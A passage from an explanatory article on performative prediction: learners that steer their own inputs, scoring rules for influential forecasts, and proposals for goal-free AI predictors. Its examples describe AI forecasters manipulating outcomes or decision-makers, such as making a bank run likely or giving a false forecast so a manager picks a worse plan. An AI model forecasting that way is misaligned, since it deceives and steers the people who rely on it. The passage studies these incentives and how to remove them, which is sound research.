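In each case, the lender must have kept a record of its predictions.

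### Learners that steer by accident

A learner could steer what it predicts even if no one programmed it to account for its influence. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when this happens. They call it auto-induced distributional shift when a learner changes the distribution of its own inputs, and they call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

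In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes all the variation in the other at the next step, which raises the error now and lowers it later. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to use the trick, although the measure of error hadn't changed. Selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their current task easier.

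The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. The objective includes only the current reward, so the learner should always defect. Again, ordinary training produced the intended behavior and population-based training often didn't.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed this test even without a population, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, with defecting after defection, which gives −0.5. Its estimates for the current action therefore included the effect of the previous one.

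Rotating the learners among copies of the environment largely solved the problem in both tests, because each learner's investment then benefited whichever learner came next. But with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%. Some change was inevitable in the simulation, so the experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase the change, but not how large the change would be among real users.

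### Evidence from deployed systems

Later research still relies partly on simulation. *EchoTrace* (2026) studies recommenders based on language models. It adds a fixed fraction of their recommendations to users' histories and takes the rest from users' real choices. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, who found that training on users already exposed to recommendations makes their behaviour more alike without making them better off.

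Evidence from real use covers parts of the loop. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite a study of the property website Zillow, whose home price predictions affect sale prices. For language models, *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people changed their prompts to get better results and became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. It also cites an analysis of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which found that users explored at first and later stuck to what worked, and that their early conversations shaped their long-term habits.

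These findings are good evidence that people respond to models. They don't show what happens when developers retrain the models on those responses, or that any deployed system has learned to steer its users.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence an event gets the best expected score only by reporting its true probability. Squared error has this property. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts have influence, for every such rule the best-scoring forecast can fail to be a fixed point, even if there is exactly one fixed point and the event's probability changes less than the forecast does. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

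One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run. Depositors read the forecast, and the probability of a run becomes

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the AI announces a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 for a bank run, that becomes the run's actual probability. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts above. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the run becomes 94.6% likely and the error falls to 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI that minimised its error would therefore make a bank run very likely and overstate its probability.

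In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly chosen patterns of influence, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the outcome probabilities it brought about.

For events with two outcomes, a different rule can make the gap between the best forecast and the actual probability as small as one likes. One such rule gives the score e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p), where the designer chooses K. In the petrol example, with K = 20, the best forecast is 0.45 and the actual probability is 0.425. However, a small error near 0.9 reduces the expected score about nine million times as much as the same error near 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee penalizes errors very unevenly in this way, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative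 Binary Prediction*, finds simple rules that discourage manipulation in a model that also includes audits.

Another option is to change the training instead of the score. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers training that adjusts a forecast as if the outcome's probability were fixed, as the retrained newspaper does. Such training can settle only at fixed points. If there are several, the one it reaches depends on where training starts, not on which would score best. Selection among models could still reintroduce steering, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

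### Forecasting each possible response

A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid-19. Suppose a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, which lets the virus spread. Then both forecasts are wrong, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever people do. A causal graph guarantees the existence of a correct conditional forecast exactly when the response d-separates the forecast from the outcome.

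A forecaster scored on accuracy can therefore have an incentive to influence how people respond to its forecasts. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and can choose plan A, which works 50% of the time, or plan B, which works 25% of the time. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A a 20% chance and reports B's chance honestly, the manager chooses B and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The manager never tries plan A, so the false forecast is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

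Their remedy uses the fact that the expected squared error has two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecaster's inaccuracy and the second is the unpredictability of the event. In the petrol example, the parts are 0 and 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4, and 0.04 and 0.16 for a forecast of 0. Scoring only the first part removes the reward for steering the outcome, so the best forecast is 0.4. The person paying the forecaster has to estimate q, which requires at least two outcomes under the same response. This makes the method ill-suited to a single bank run. The method also gives all fixed points the same score.

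*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead makes two forecasters compete, each receiving its own score minus the other's. If both give plan A a 20% chance, the manager chooses B and neither gains. If one switches to the true 50%, a manager who believes the more favourable forecast chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster receives the higher score. A forecaster no longer gains by making the event more predictable, because that improves both scores equally.

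Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum competition has this effect. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same facts. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained to compete became more accurate about every action. Forecasters trained on accuracy alone learned to manipulate the decision-maker's choice and left the decision-maker worse off.

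### AI systems that only predict

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that answer questions but have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even such a system might in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling prophecies to make. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the system report a set of answers instead of picking one. For the bank, a set that treats the three fixed points equally would presumably include both 0.1 and 0.9, so the system would avoid the choice, but depositors would learn little from its answer.

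In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor that is never rewarded for the consequences of its published predictions. They treat publishing a forecast as an intervention. In the petrol example, the predictor would estimate the probability of a shortage under do(p) for every p, which amounts to learning the formula for q. Separate software would then decide what to publish. If several forecasts would come true, it would choose among them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to fewer bank runs. If none would come true, it could publish one that comes close.

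The paper sets out requirements and proofs rather than a working system. One requirement, which is easy to break without noticing, is that developers must not choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release. For example, if a newspaper tried both of its petrol forecasters in public and kept the one with the lower error, it would keep the one that publishes 0.
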